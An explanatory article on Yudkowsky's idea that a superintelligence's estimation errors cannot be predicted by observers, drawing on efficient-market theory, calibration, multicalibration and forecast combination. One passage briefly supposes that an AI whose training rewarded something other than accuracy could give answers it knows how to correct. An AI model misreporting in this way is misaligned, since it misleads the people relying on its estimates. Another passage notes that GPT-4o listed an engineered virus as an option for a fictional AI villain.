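# Epistemic efficiency of superintelligence and the predictability of its errors

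## What the claim says

A reasoning system is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), described this property on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many entries around 2015. He expects it of a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at practically every cognitive task. He took the idea from the efficient-market hypothesis in economics, which holds roughly that nobody can reliably predict the next move of a heavily traded share price.

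Yudkowsky's standard example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the exact number, and its estimate will almost certainly be wrong. But we should not expect the estimate to be 10% too high. He argues that any reasoning that led us to expect this error is also available to the superintelligence, which can lower its estimate itself.

### The definitions

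In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines two kinds of efficiency, both relative to you and within a domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if "you cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. He calls an agent simply "efficient" if it has both properties relative to all of humanity in every domain, and says such an agent is almost surely superintelligent.

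An agent is efficient relative to an observer if she cannot improve its estimates by acting on her beliefs about its errors. Write T for the true value, A for the agent's estimate, and T − A for the residual. Let c be any rule for correcting the estimate that uses only what the observer knows and can compute. Formally, efficiency means that for every such rule, the squared error of A + c, averaged over the domain, is no smaller than that of A. The rule could be "take off 10%" or "take off 10% when the star is red", so errors that tend to be too high or too low only within a recognisable group of cases also count against efficiency.

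"Direction" here means the direction of the average error, which can differ from the direction of most errors. Suppose that nine times in ten the truth lies 1 unit above the estimate, and one time in ten it lies 9 units below. The observer would win most bets that the estimate is too low. Yet the average residual is zero, and raising every estimate by 1 would increase the mean squared error from 9 to 10. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about share prices in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that prices rise on most days, but rarer, larger falls can balance the rises.

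The epistemic definition is demanding because the agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the one any human or human institution uses. If the truth were sometimes a hypothesis that people could consider but the agent could not, people would sometimes predict better than the agent.

Unlike epistemic efficiency, instrumental efficiency is relative to an agent's goals. Two very good predictors who start from the same information tend to converge because they are predicting the same reality, but two very good planners may choose different plans because they may have different goals. An instrumentally efficient agent is therefore one whose *means* you cannot improve on, whether or not its goals are good.

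### Relative to whom, and where

Both properties are relative to another agent. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another essay on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call this "relative efficiency" and restate the definitions using Alice and Bob: Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within a domain, if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice is mistaken there. They reuse the star example, this time with our own Sun and visiting aliens who have millennia of science behind them. The aliens will miscount the Sun's hydrogen, but it would be silly to predict that they will probably guess 10% low because they will forget how light hydrogen is.

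"Any of the ways" is a little stronger than Arbital's wording. Bob might notice that Alice's stated margins of error are too narrow without having any idea whether her next estimate is too high or too low. She could then still count as efficient under Arbital's older definition, but not under the newer one.

Chess shows that efficiency depends on the observer. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, plays a move that looks bad to an amateur, the amateur looks at the board again to see what he missed. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to the amateur, who should not expect to find a better move unaided. But Carlsen is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human.

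An opponent who is only moderately stronger than you will usually win but will still sometimes make a real blunder that you can see. An agent is efficient relative to you only when it is so much stronger that an odd-looking move makes you doubt your own analysis instead of the move. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, Yudkowsky describes how such a gap opened in chess. An engine from 1985 might lose to a decent amateur and have quirks a person could spot, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. By 2015, an unaided person could find no such quirk in the best engines. Someone using a second engine would count as a different observer.

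Even in 2015, Yudkowsky did not think the best chess programs were efficient relative to humanity as a whole. An ordinary player should assume they can't improve on the program's moves, but a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move.

The domain matters as much as the observer. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a related entry, considers a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he can foresee what it might do in the wider world, where he knows it will not reach out and knock the board over. A powerful agent is also not necessarily efficient. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires a chief executive whose failings many traders had recognised for years. The traders could not profit by correcting the mistake, so it persisted, and the company was not instrumentally efficient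 relative to them.

### Bias, noise and scores

The rest of the subject needs four statistical terms. The first two, bias and noise, describe errors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain them in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with rifle shots at a target. A biased team's shots land close together but off to one side, so a spectator would bet on the next shot landing there too. A noisy team's shots scatter around the bull's-eye, and the spectator has little idea where the next will land.

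Suppose five stars each have a true value of 100 on some scale. Estimates of 108, 111, 110, 109 and 112 are biased because they are 10 too high on average. An observer who knows this can subtract 10 from each, which cuts the average miss from 10 to 1.2. Estimates of 90, 112, 97, 108 and 93 are noisy. They miss by 8 on average, but their mean is 100, so adding or subtracting a constant can only raise their mean squared error.

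What counts as noise also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose the two high figures in the second list came from one telescope and the three low ones from another, and the pattern holds for other stars. An observer who knows which telescope produced each figure can correct two biases, while everyone else still sees random scatter. Being efficient relative to her is therefore a stricter requirement than being efficient relative to the others.

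The other two terms apply to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. In Dawid's example, from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events given a 30% probability occur in the long run. If it rains on only 60 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance, her 70% forecasts are too high, and anyone who has kept the record can lower the next one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and it rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

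Calibration is easy to achieve if the predictions don't have to be useful. A spectator who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated about the next move by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance.

The Brier score, which comes from the same paper, penalises uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones. Its usual modern form is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 for something that happened scores 0.01, a forecast of 0.6 for something that did not scores 0.36, and the average is 0.185. (Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports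 70%, and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

The score also indicates how much of an error can be predictable. Over the 100 days with a 70% forecast and 60 days of rain, the forecaster scores 0.25. An observer who lowers every forecast to 60% scores 0.24, so only 0.01 of the forecaster's error was predictable. The other 0.24 remains until somebody learns which days will be wet, and a forecaster could score 0.24 and still be efficient relative to that observer.

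### What the claim does not say

An agent can be efficient without being omniscient. Yudkowsky compares an efficient agent to a time machine that looks ahead and outputs whichever action leads to the most of what it is set to maximise. He warns that this metaphor overstates the agent's abilities, since the machine could unlock a 4096-bit encryption key at once and a bounded superintelligence could not. Small uncertainties also grow exponentially in chaotic systems, and Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits prediction at any level of intelligence. Their example is the weather, where simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than the historical averages for the place. Several readers replied, correctly, that such limits leave plenty of room above human ability. The efficiency claim is compatible with both points because it compares the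 agent with an observer whose predictions are also limited by chaos.

An efficient system can still make large errors. Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from AI Impacts, shows that the uncertainty in the ball's path grows about fivefold at each bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks it bounces off after 12 bounces. An efficient system asked for the ball's position after that could be badly wrong, but no one could predict in which direction. A system can also be very accurate without being efficient. If it always overshoots by a tenth of a percent, it is not efficient relative to anyone who has noticed.

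Confusing unpredictable errors with unpredictable *conduct* is a subtler mistake, because the two are related. If you could foresee every move of a chess program, you could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky discusses this in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character much smarter than himself. The entry's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they were confident that the moves would lead to wins.

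Yudkowsky separates the two kinds of prediction by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realised, because Deep Blue rated it above every alternative. If RandomBlue surprises you, it has probably landed on a move you were right to think poor. Unpredictability alone is therefore not a sign of efficiency. Efficient behaviour can also be entirely predictable. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player will not surprise someone who already knows the best play.

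### What the claim is for

Yudkowsky uses efficiency mainly as a short answer to a common argument, that a superintelligence will fail because it will overlook something the speaker has just thought of. For example, someone might argue that it will not understand self-sacrifice and so will misjudge what people do when cornered. But if the speaker can see that leaving out self-sacrifice makes a prediction wrong in a known direction, then an efficient agent has already allowed for it.

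The same reasoning applies to the instrumental version. Suppose someone claims that an AI built to make paperclips would adopt plan X, and you can think of a plan Y that yields more paperclips. You can conclude that the AI would not adopt X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. It might not adopt Y either, because there may be an even better plan. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, whose villain, an AI, tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, whether Ultron had more effective options, and its list included an engineered virus.

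The appeal to efficiency refutes "the AI will overlook X" only if the AI is efficient about X relative to the speaker, and it doesn't show that any particular system is. In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, one commenter objects that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs to assume efficiency. People mostly have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways, he writes, and neither the safety problem nor the economic value changes in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. According to the reply, efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but it is very plausible given enough cognitive power and has familiar precedents in market prices and superhuman game-playing. The commenter seems right about the danger, since a system can do great harm long before its errors become unpredictable. The appeal to efficiency does work for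 film villains whose plans have holes.

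## How markets remove predictable errors

Yudkowsky models epistemic efficiency on market prices. Economists can explain why errors in these prices are hard to predict. Anyone who can predict an error can profit by trading on it, and those trades correct the price.

### A share that is 10% too cheap

Ignoring interest and risk for now, suppose everything known about a company implies that its share will be worth $100 next month, on average, but the share sells for $90 today. Investors are offering 100,000 shares at $90, another 100,000 at $91, and so on.

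A fund that spots the mistake buys the first 100,000 shares and expects to make $10 on each. The cheapest remaining shares cost $91, so the fund expects to make only $9 a share on the next batch and $8 on the one after that. It stops after buying the batch at $99, and expects to make $5.5 million in total. The next person to spot the mistake has nothing to gain, because the cheapest share now costs $100. The opportunity disappears even faster if several funds compete for it, or if the sellers work out the share's value themselves and raise their prices before anyone buys.

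On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario Bros. The people selling him the shares have probably heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first hedge fund to find out would buy shares and push the price up. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred to call the efficient market hypothesis the "inexploitable prices hypothesis", because people take "efficient" to mean that markets are wise or just. They accept that there are exceptions, and say that some of their friends made good money by foreseeing what COVID lockdowns would do to share prices.

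The corrected price can still be badly wrong. Suppose the share will be worth either $130 or $70 next month, with equal chances. A price of $90 is off by $40 or $20, and a price of $100 is off by $30 either way. The fund's trading has only cut the mean squared error from 1,000 to 900, but nobody can now tell whether the price is too high or too low.

### Samuelson's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out what this implies for price movements in a 1965 paper, *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The simplest case is a futures contract, an agreement to buy something at a set price on a later date. Let S be the price of wheat on the delivery date, and suppose the contract's price F always equals the expected value of S given everything known at the time. Writing E with a subscript for an expectation formed on a given day, the expected price tomorrow is

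E_today[F_tomorrow] = E_today[E_tomorrow[S]] = E_today[S] = F_today.

The middle step holds because if you expected, on average, to raise your estimate tomorrow, you should raise it now. Suppose a crop report due tomorrow is equally likely to be good, which would put the contract at $4, or bad, which would put it at $6. Today's price is then $5. Everyone knows that the price will move by a dollar tomorrow, but not in which direction.

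Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. People often confuse it with a random walk, which strictly also requires every change to be independent of earlier ones and to come from the same distribution. In the *Samuelson Interview* (2018), a conversation with the economist Robert Merton, Samuelson says that he never believed in the true random walk, in which a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac. Real price changes don't all come from one distribution. French and Roll found that US share prices varied 72 times as much per hour during trading as over a weekend. An observer can therefore predict the size of price movements without being able to predict their direction, just as she might know that an efficient agent's estimate is rough without knowing how to improve it.

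The thing being priced can itself be predictable. If wheat is always expensive just before the harvest, a contract for delivery in that month will be expensive from the start, and its price need not rise as the month approaches. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, extended the theorem to shares, assuming that a share's price equals the expected value of its future dividends, discounted for the wait. Investors also need a return for holding shares, so the theorem allows for a steady upward drift in price.

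Samuelson's theorem assumes that prices equal expected values and shows how they then behave. Traders have to make that assumption true.

### Which information?

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He thought this too vague to test, so he sorted the tests by the information they concern:

- **Weak form:** past prices.
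- **Semi-strong form:** other plainly public information too, such as earnings announcements.
- **Strong form:** any relevant information, including what only insiders know.

Each form corresponds to a different observer, so a market could be efficient relative to someone with a price chart but inefficient relative to a company director. Fama's formal condition is that no trading rule using only the given information can have an expected return above the normal one, which resembles the definition of epistemic efficiency. *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis* (Merton, 1985) makes the comparison with an observer explicit by describing the information in a price as high quality relative to what individual participants have.

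In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and limited evidence against the third. By the time of his 1991 paper, *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, better data had shown that past returns predict daily and weekly returns, though the effect was very small for individual shares. Newer studies had also confirmed that corporate insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect.

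### What the mechanism needs

Markets would be certain to be efficient if trading and information cost nothing and everyone agreed on what the information implied, but Fama pointed out that real markets can be efficient without these conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, efficiency follows naturally from competition, fairly free entry and cheap information.

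In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), his book about when an individual can expect to outdo established institutions, Yudkowsky gives a longer list of reasons why markets have few predictable errors. Finance firms offer people with physics doctorates millions of dollars to enter the field, and pay them more if they beat a benchmark. Traders soon learn whether they were right, and thousands of them can correct a price without asking anyone's permission. He thinks the short-term relative prices of large companies' shares are the best estimates our civilisation produces, and doesn't think he can improve on them.

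The $90 share could stay underpriced if one of the conditions failed. If only 100 shares were for sale at that price, a buyer could make at most $1,000, and no fund would pay an analyst to look. If the price took ten years to reach $100, the 11% gain would come to about 1% a year, and most investors could do better elsewhere. This is one reason to limit the comparison to short periods, as Yudkowsky does on Arbital with his example of a 10% change within a month.

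Traders also need a way to bet against a price. If the share sold for $110, a trader could borrow one, sell it, and later buy it back for $100. This is called short selling. If nobody will lend her a share, she can only decline to buy, and enthusiasts can keep the price too high.

The most important condition is that somebody who can correct the error gains by doing so. Yudkowsky's main example of a case where this condition fails is the Bank of Japan. Following several economists who wrote blogs, he believed the bank was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. He thought he could disagree with the bank's specialists because the usual reason for trusting a price doesn't apply to the bank's policy. Only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors get no bonus if the economy grows. An investor who sees the mistake can't profit by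 betting against Japanese shares, because other investors have seen it too, and their trades have already lowered the share prices without changing the policy.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan changed course under a new governor and set out to double the money supply. Japan's real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%, and Yudkowsky treats this as confirmation. It is weak evidence, since the growth could have had other causes, and he himself calls the example cherry-picked. His argument about incentives is more convincing, but it shows only that a mistake by the experts could last. He still needed the economics to show that they had made one.

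Corporations can go on making known mistakes for the same reason. The traders who knew that a chief executive was failing could sell until the share price reflected his poor management, but their selling did not remove him. The share price can therefore be an efficient forecast even when the company is run inefficiently. Yudkowsky adds that most companies don't even run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes. He argues that if companies were efficient planners, you could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

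One reader of the Arbital entry wonders why a company that adopted better methods wouldn't eventually outcompete the rest. Some probably do, but competition between companies corrects errors much more slowly than trading does, because a company can survive a bad decision for years if its other decisions are good.

### Why some predictable error remains

Even a market that meets all these conditions keeps some predictable errors if information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody could recover the cost of doing research. People would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect what research could uncover.

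In their model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of two random parts, θ and ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay try to infer θ from the price, since a high price suggests that informed traders are buying. They can't be sure, because the price also moves with random changes in supply. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of what they learned, and their advantage shrinks. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups do equally well.

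Grossman and Stiglitz solve one version of the model exactly. When some traders pay and others don't, their result comes to

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, then ρ² is about 0.89, so the price reveals most but not all of what the informed traders know. Cheaper information brings ρ² closer to 1. The randomness of supply does not appear in the formula. More randomness hides more information, but this makes research more profitable, which draws in just enough extra informed traders to cancel the effect.

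The market therefore has errors that traders who pay for information can predict, and the profit from those errors pays them for their work. Yudkowsky agrees that a liquid market should be just exploitable enough to pay competent professionals what they could earn elsewhere. Fama accepted the point too, and by 1991 he called the extreme version of the efficient-market hypothesis "surely false". He preferred Michael Jensen's weaker version, in which prices reflect information until acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. If researching and trading our $90 share costs $2 a share, traders stop buying at about $98, and the last $2 of the $10 error remains because nobody can profit by removing it.

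### Was the share really too cheap?

The example has ignored risk. Suppose the $100 is a year away and investors want an 11% annual return for holding a share this risky. Then $90 is already the right price, so there is no error to correct.

A test of whether prices are right needs a model of the return that investors normally require, so an odd result could mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is bad. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Some estimates suggest that up to 40% of the variation in share returns over two to ten years is predictable. One possible explanation comes from models that Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers had proposed, in which prices wander far from true values and return slowly, a pattern that short-term tests would hardly detect. Fama leans towards another explanation, that the return investors reasonably require changes with business conditions.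 But he concedes that the tests can't establish this and probably never will.

He puts more trust in event studies, which measure how quickly prices respond to an announcement. The normal return over a day or two is tiny, so the choice of model for estimating it hardly matters. These studies mostly support market efficiency.

The same ambiguity makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When someone makes steady money by selling options (contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out if a price moves far enough), Yudkowsky suspects a hidden risk that will one day wipe out the gains. He will often be right, but someone who explained every success this way could never discover that a market was inefficient.

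An AI's estimate of a physical quantity doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to be paid for bearing its risk. Where the true value is known, an observer can compare the estimate with it directly.

### The trader, the profit and the price inside an AI

Within a single AI, the AI's estimate plays the role of the market price. Any line of reasoning that could reveal an error in the estimate plays the role of a trader, and whatever leads the AI to act on what it finds plays the role of the trader's profit.

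Samuelson's proof doesn't involve traders, so it applies unchanged to an AI's estimates. If an estimate is the expected value given everything the AI knows, the AI can't expect its next revision to raise or lower the estimate on average. By itself, this makes the AI efficient only relative to observers who know nothing it doesn't. To be efficient relative to humanity, the AI must also have, or be able to work out, any information we could use to correct it.

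I think the weakest part of the analogy between a market and an AI is that a market gets outside help in removing its predictable errors. Anyone who knows something the other traders don't can buy or sell, which moves the price to reflect what she knows. Someone who finds a mistake in an AI's estimate can change the estimate only if the AI takes her advice. Otherwise, the AI has to find the mistake itself. Traders also come from many backgrounds and make different mistakes, while lines of reasoning inside one AI may all share a blind spot that no outsider can profit from correcting.

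The profit motive is easier to replace. A mind that is trying to be accurate doesn't need to be paid to correct an estimate, because concluding that the estimate is 10% too high already means having a lower one. It can also lower an estimate as easily as raise it, whereas a trader who wants to bet against an overpriced asset may have to borrow it and find a buyer. Grossman and Stiglitz's result still applies weakly to an AI, because thinking takes computing time. An AI might sensibly leave a small error uncorrected, and a person who spent a year on the question might find it.

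Another reader of the Arbital entry condenses the argument into two premises: an AI will not knowingly be biased, and a superintelligence can predict its own remaining errors better than humans can. If it can predict every error that we can, and corrects each one, none are left for us to predict. In this argument, the superintelligence finds and corrects its own errors as traders correct a market's, but it does so to avoid bias rather than to make a profit.

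Corporations show why even the first premise needs support. A company can publish a sales forecast that some of its employees know is too high, because nobody with the authority to change it wants to. An AI could likewise give answers it has the knowledge to correct if its training, the nearest thing it has to trading, rewarded something other than accuracy.

An AI may also lack the quick feedback that traders get. A trader who misjudges next month's share price soon loses money, but nobody will ever count the hydrogen atoms in a star. An AI can learn to estimate that number well only from other questions whose answers become known.

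## Being more accurate than you and being beyond your correction

An outsider can also use questions with known answers to check whether an AI's errors are predictable, provided she defines "predictable" so that data could show they aren't.

Write Y for the true value, X for the agent's estimate and I for the observer's information, which may include an estimate of her own. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to her if

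E[Y − X | X, I] = 0.

Given the agent's estimate and everything else she knows, she expects the residual to average zero. She should then adopt X as it stands. Philosophers use a similar condition to define deference to an expert.

This is another form of the earlier definition, in which no correction lowers the mean squared error. Adding a correction c to the estimate changes the mean squared error by E[c²] − 2E[c(Y − X)]. If the formula holds, the second term is zero because c depends only on X and I, so any non-zero correction raises the error by E[c²]. If the expected residual is a non-zero amount m, adding m lowers the error by E[m²]. For the forecaster who said 70% on days when it rained 60% of the time, m was −0.1, so an observer could improve her Brier score by m², or 0.01.

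The formula conditions on X because some errors become predictable only once the estimate is known. Suppose an AI exaggerates differences between stars, so that its high estimates are too high and its low ones too low. An observer who hasn't seen the next estimate can't predict which way it will err, but once she sees that it is high, she can correct it downward.

### From zero average error to no usable pattern

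An agent can satisfy weaker versions of the formula, depending on how many patterns the observer can look for in the residuals. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines several versions for algorithms that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a customer will repay a mortgage. The motivation was fairness, because a bank's algorithm might give every member of a poor community the same low probability, leading the bank to turn away people who would have repaid.

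The weakest version, zero average error, requires the average prediction over a group to match the average true probability within some tolerance. Suppose every customer in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, but the algorithm randomly assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the other half. The average error is zero, but anyone who sees the predictions can replace each with 50%, which cuts the Brier score from 0.5 to 0.25.

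An algorithm that gives customers a 100% chance of repaying a loan when only half of them repay is not calibrated. But a calibrated algorithm can still miss differences between customers. If half the customers are certain to repay and the other half are certain not to, an algorithm that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, yet an observer who can tell the two halves apart can correct every prediction.

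Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, C. Multiaccuracy requires only zero average error within each of those groups. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, give a more general definition that is closer to the efficiency formula. In their version, C is a class of "auditors". Each auditor is a function c that takes the details of a case, x, and the prediction, f(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1. With y for the outcome, the predictor is multicalibrated if, for every auditor in C,

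|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

An auditor that returns 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else measures the average residual in that group, multiplied by the group's share of all cases. If the auditors use x but not the prediction, the same inequality defines multiaccuracy. The algorithm that predicts 100% or 0% at random would pass auditors that use only the customers' records, but would fail an auditor that also uses its predictions.

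Efficiency is the case where γ is zero and C contains every correction available to the observer. When γ is positive, the guarantee is weak for small groups. If γ is 0.01, predictions can be off by 0.1 on average for a group that makes up 10% of cases, and completely wrong for a group that makes up 1%.

### Why the observer has to be bounded

Taken literally, the efficiency formula is too strict. A mathematical expectation given I reflects everything that follows from I, however long it would take to work out. Suppose Y is the smaller of two prime numbers and the observer knows their product, which is 4,096 bits long. The product determines Y, so the expected value of Y given I is Y itself. An agent that could not factor the number would then count as inefficient relative to the observer, even though she could not factor it either and has no idea whether the agent's guess is too high or too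 low.

The earlier definition avoided this problem by counting only corrections that the observer can compute. The natural way to read "relative to you" in the definition on Arbital is as the same restriction on C.

The restriction also separates bad predictions from bad luck. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can pick out the people who did well and find that they did better than an algorithm predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that forecasts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. It gives each day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. Rain then falls on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as B's but got a much worse forecast. This is true, but nobody could have known a year earlier which days would be sunny.

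If the collection C included every possible group, down to single individuals, an algorithm would have to know everyone's true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that someone could identify from the available data with a limited amount of computation.

With a limited C, a predictor can be beyond correction without knowing the truth. For any collection of large enough groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. The simplest version of their procedure, which gives multiaccuracy, starts by assigning everyone 50%. It then looks for a group whose average prediction is off, shifts that group's predictions by the difference, and repeats until no group needs a shift. The full version does the same for the people within each group who share a prediction.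 (Błasiok and colleagues prove that minimising squared error over neural networks also gives multicalibration, for all but a few network sizes.)

Searching for errors takes more work as C grows. In the general procedure, the number of known outcomes required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. The claim that an agent is efficient relative to all of humanity requires C to contain every correction that any person or institution could work out. Nobody can list all these corrections, so nobody can verify the claim by checking each one, but a single correction that reliably works would refute it.

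### A more accurate forecaster you can still correct

Suppose an AI and a human make unbiased estimates of the same quantity, and their errors are independent. The AI's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the human's has a standard deviation of 2, so their mean squared errors are 1 and 4. There is no other information about the quantity.

If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the mean squared error of the combination is

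(1 − w)² + 4w².

The expected squared error of the weighted average reaches its minimum of 0.8 when w, the weight on the human's figure, is 1/5. If the AI's figure is 100 and the human's is 110, the best estimate is 102. The human should expect the truth to lie a fifth of the way from the AI's figure to her own, so she can predict the direction of the AI's error. The AI is therefore not efficient relative to her, even though it is far more accurate.

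If the errors follow a normal distribution, her figure is closer to the truth than the AI's only about 30% of the time, but the true value is on her side of the AI's figure about 65% of the time. So although it would be foolish to replace the AI's estimate with her own, she would be right to move it a little toward hers.

In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the optimal weights for combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the research since then, reports that the optimally weighted combination never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast, provided the forecasts are unbiased and the weights are right.

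As the AI becomes more accurate, the human's correction shrinks but does not disappear. If the AI's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, her weight would fall to about 0.25%, and including her estimate would cut the mean squared error by the same fraction. As long as the errors are independent, her weight reaches zero only if the AI is perfect, though in practice she would stop correcting it well before then.

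The AI could also remove the predictable error by asking for her estimate. If it saw her estimate of 110 and reported 102, she would have no further information with which to correct it.

An AI that is efficient relative to a human must be at least as accurate as she is. If her estimates were better, she could correct the AI's by substituting her own every time. However, an AI can be at least as accurate as she is without being efficient relative to her.

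A less accurate forecaster can also help improve a more accurate one's probabilities. Suppose 100 patients look alike to every model in some class. The models give each patient a 30% chance of falling ill, and 30 do. A doctor marks 20 patients as likely to fall ill, and 12 of these do, along with 18 of the other 80. If we read her judgments as forecasts of 100% for the marked patients and 0% for the rest, her Brier score is 0.26, which is worse than the models' 0.21. But forecasting 60% for the marked patients and 22.5% for the rest scores 0.1875, which is better than both.

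*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) turns this into a test. It first groups together cases that no model in a given class can tell apart. If the human's forecasts still vary strongly enough with the outcomes within such a group, no model in the class can fully account for what she knows. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests using the human's forecast to predict the outcome within each group. Neither step requires the human to be more accurate than the models overall.

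### When the errors are correlated

An AI and a human who have read the same sources will tend to make some of the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always move together. The mean squared error of the combination is now

(1 − w)² + 4w² + 4r·w(1 − w),

and the human's best weight is

w = (1 − 2r)/(5 − 4r).

| Correlation r | Human's weight | Mean squared error of the combination | Best estimate if the AI says 100 and the human 110 |
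|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 102 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 101.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.75 | −25% | 0.88 | 97.5 |
| 0.9 | −57% | 0.54 | 94.3 |

The AI is efficient relative to the human's estimate only when r is exactly 0.5. The human's error then behaves like the AI's error plus unrelated noise, and she knows nothing that the AI doesn't.

When r is above 0.5, her weight is negative, and the best estimate and hers lie on opposite sides of the AI's. Suppose the only source of error is a misleading report that throws her estimate off twice as far as the AI's. Then r is 1 and her weight is −100%. If the AI estimates 100 and she estimates 110, the truth is 90. Her estimate is useful because it shows how far the report has thrown off the AI's.

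Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, describe how this could happen in economic forecasting. Early in a quarter, a commercial firm publishes the best forecast anyone could make at the time. News then arrives, but only a third of the economists in a later survey take it into account, so the survey's average moves by only a third of what it should. The best forecast is now three times the survey's figure minus twice the firm's. The firm's forecast is out of date, but it helps correct the survey because it shows how much of the survey's figure is due to the news. When Fair and Shiller compared real forecasts of US output one quarter ahead, two commercial forecasters got significant negative weights when paired with a survey taken later in the quarter.

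The observer has to know r to use any of these weights, and estimates of correlations between forecast errors are often unstable. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlations, and *Forecast combinations* describes large follow-up studies in which weights that ignored them did better than weights that tried to account for them. If the human knows only that r averages 0.5 over the questions she faces, no fixed weight will improve on the AI, so she may be unable to use her own estimate even if it is informative.

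So whether the human can correct the AI depends on whether her estimate, together with what she knows about both sets of errors, helps her predict the AI's residual. The AI's greater accuracy doesn't settle this, since the AI has a mean squared error of 1 and the human has a mean squared error of 4 in every row of the table.

### Two regressions that economists use

Economists have tested forecasts for predictable errors since at least the 1960s. The simplest test comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It takes a record of past forecasts X and outcomes Y, and fits the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the forecasts:

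Y = α + βX + error.

If the forecaster is efficient, α is 0 and β is 1, so the forecast itself is the best prediction of the outcome. If β is 1 but α is 5, forecasts at every level are 5 too low on average. If β is below 1 and there is no overall bias, high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low.

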